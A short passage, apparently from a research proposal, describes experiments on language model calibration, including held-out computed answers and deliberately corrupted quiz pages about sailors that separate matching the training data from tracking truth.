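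Some test questions should have answers that the corpus never states. For example, each person's membership number could be the sum of two other numbers in their biography, and the corpus could state it for everyone except a held-out group. Counting how often answers appear in the corpus would give no answer for that group. The theory predicts that the model will be calibrated even on these questions, if a small adapter can learn to predict the model's own answers to them.

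In the setup so far, the quiz pages are always right, so matching them looks identical to tracking the truth. To distinguish the two, the researchers could corrupt the pages for people with one recognizable occupation, such as sailors, so that the quiz always repeats the birthplace given in most letters. This would be a version of TruthfulQA in which the researchers know how often each claim appears in the training data. If the theory is right, the model's confidence about held-out sailors will be calibrated to the answers quiz pages would have given and badly calibrated to the sailors' true birthplaces. If the model instead followed the registers for sailors, even though every quiz page about them had followed the letters, neither counting nor the pretraining loss could explain it.
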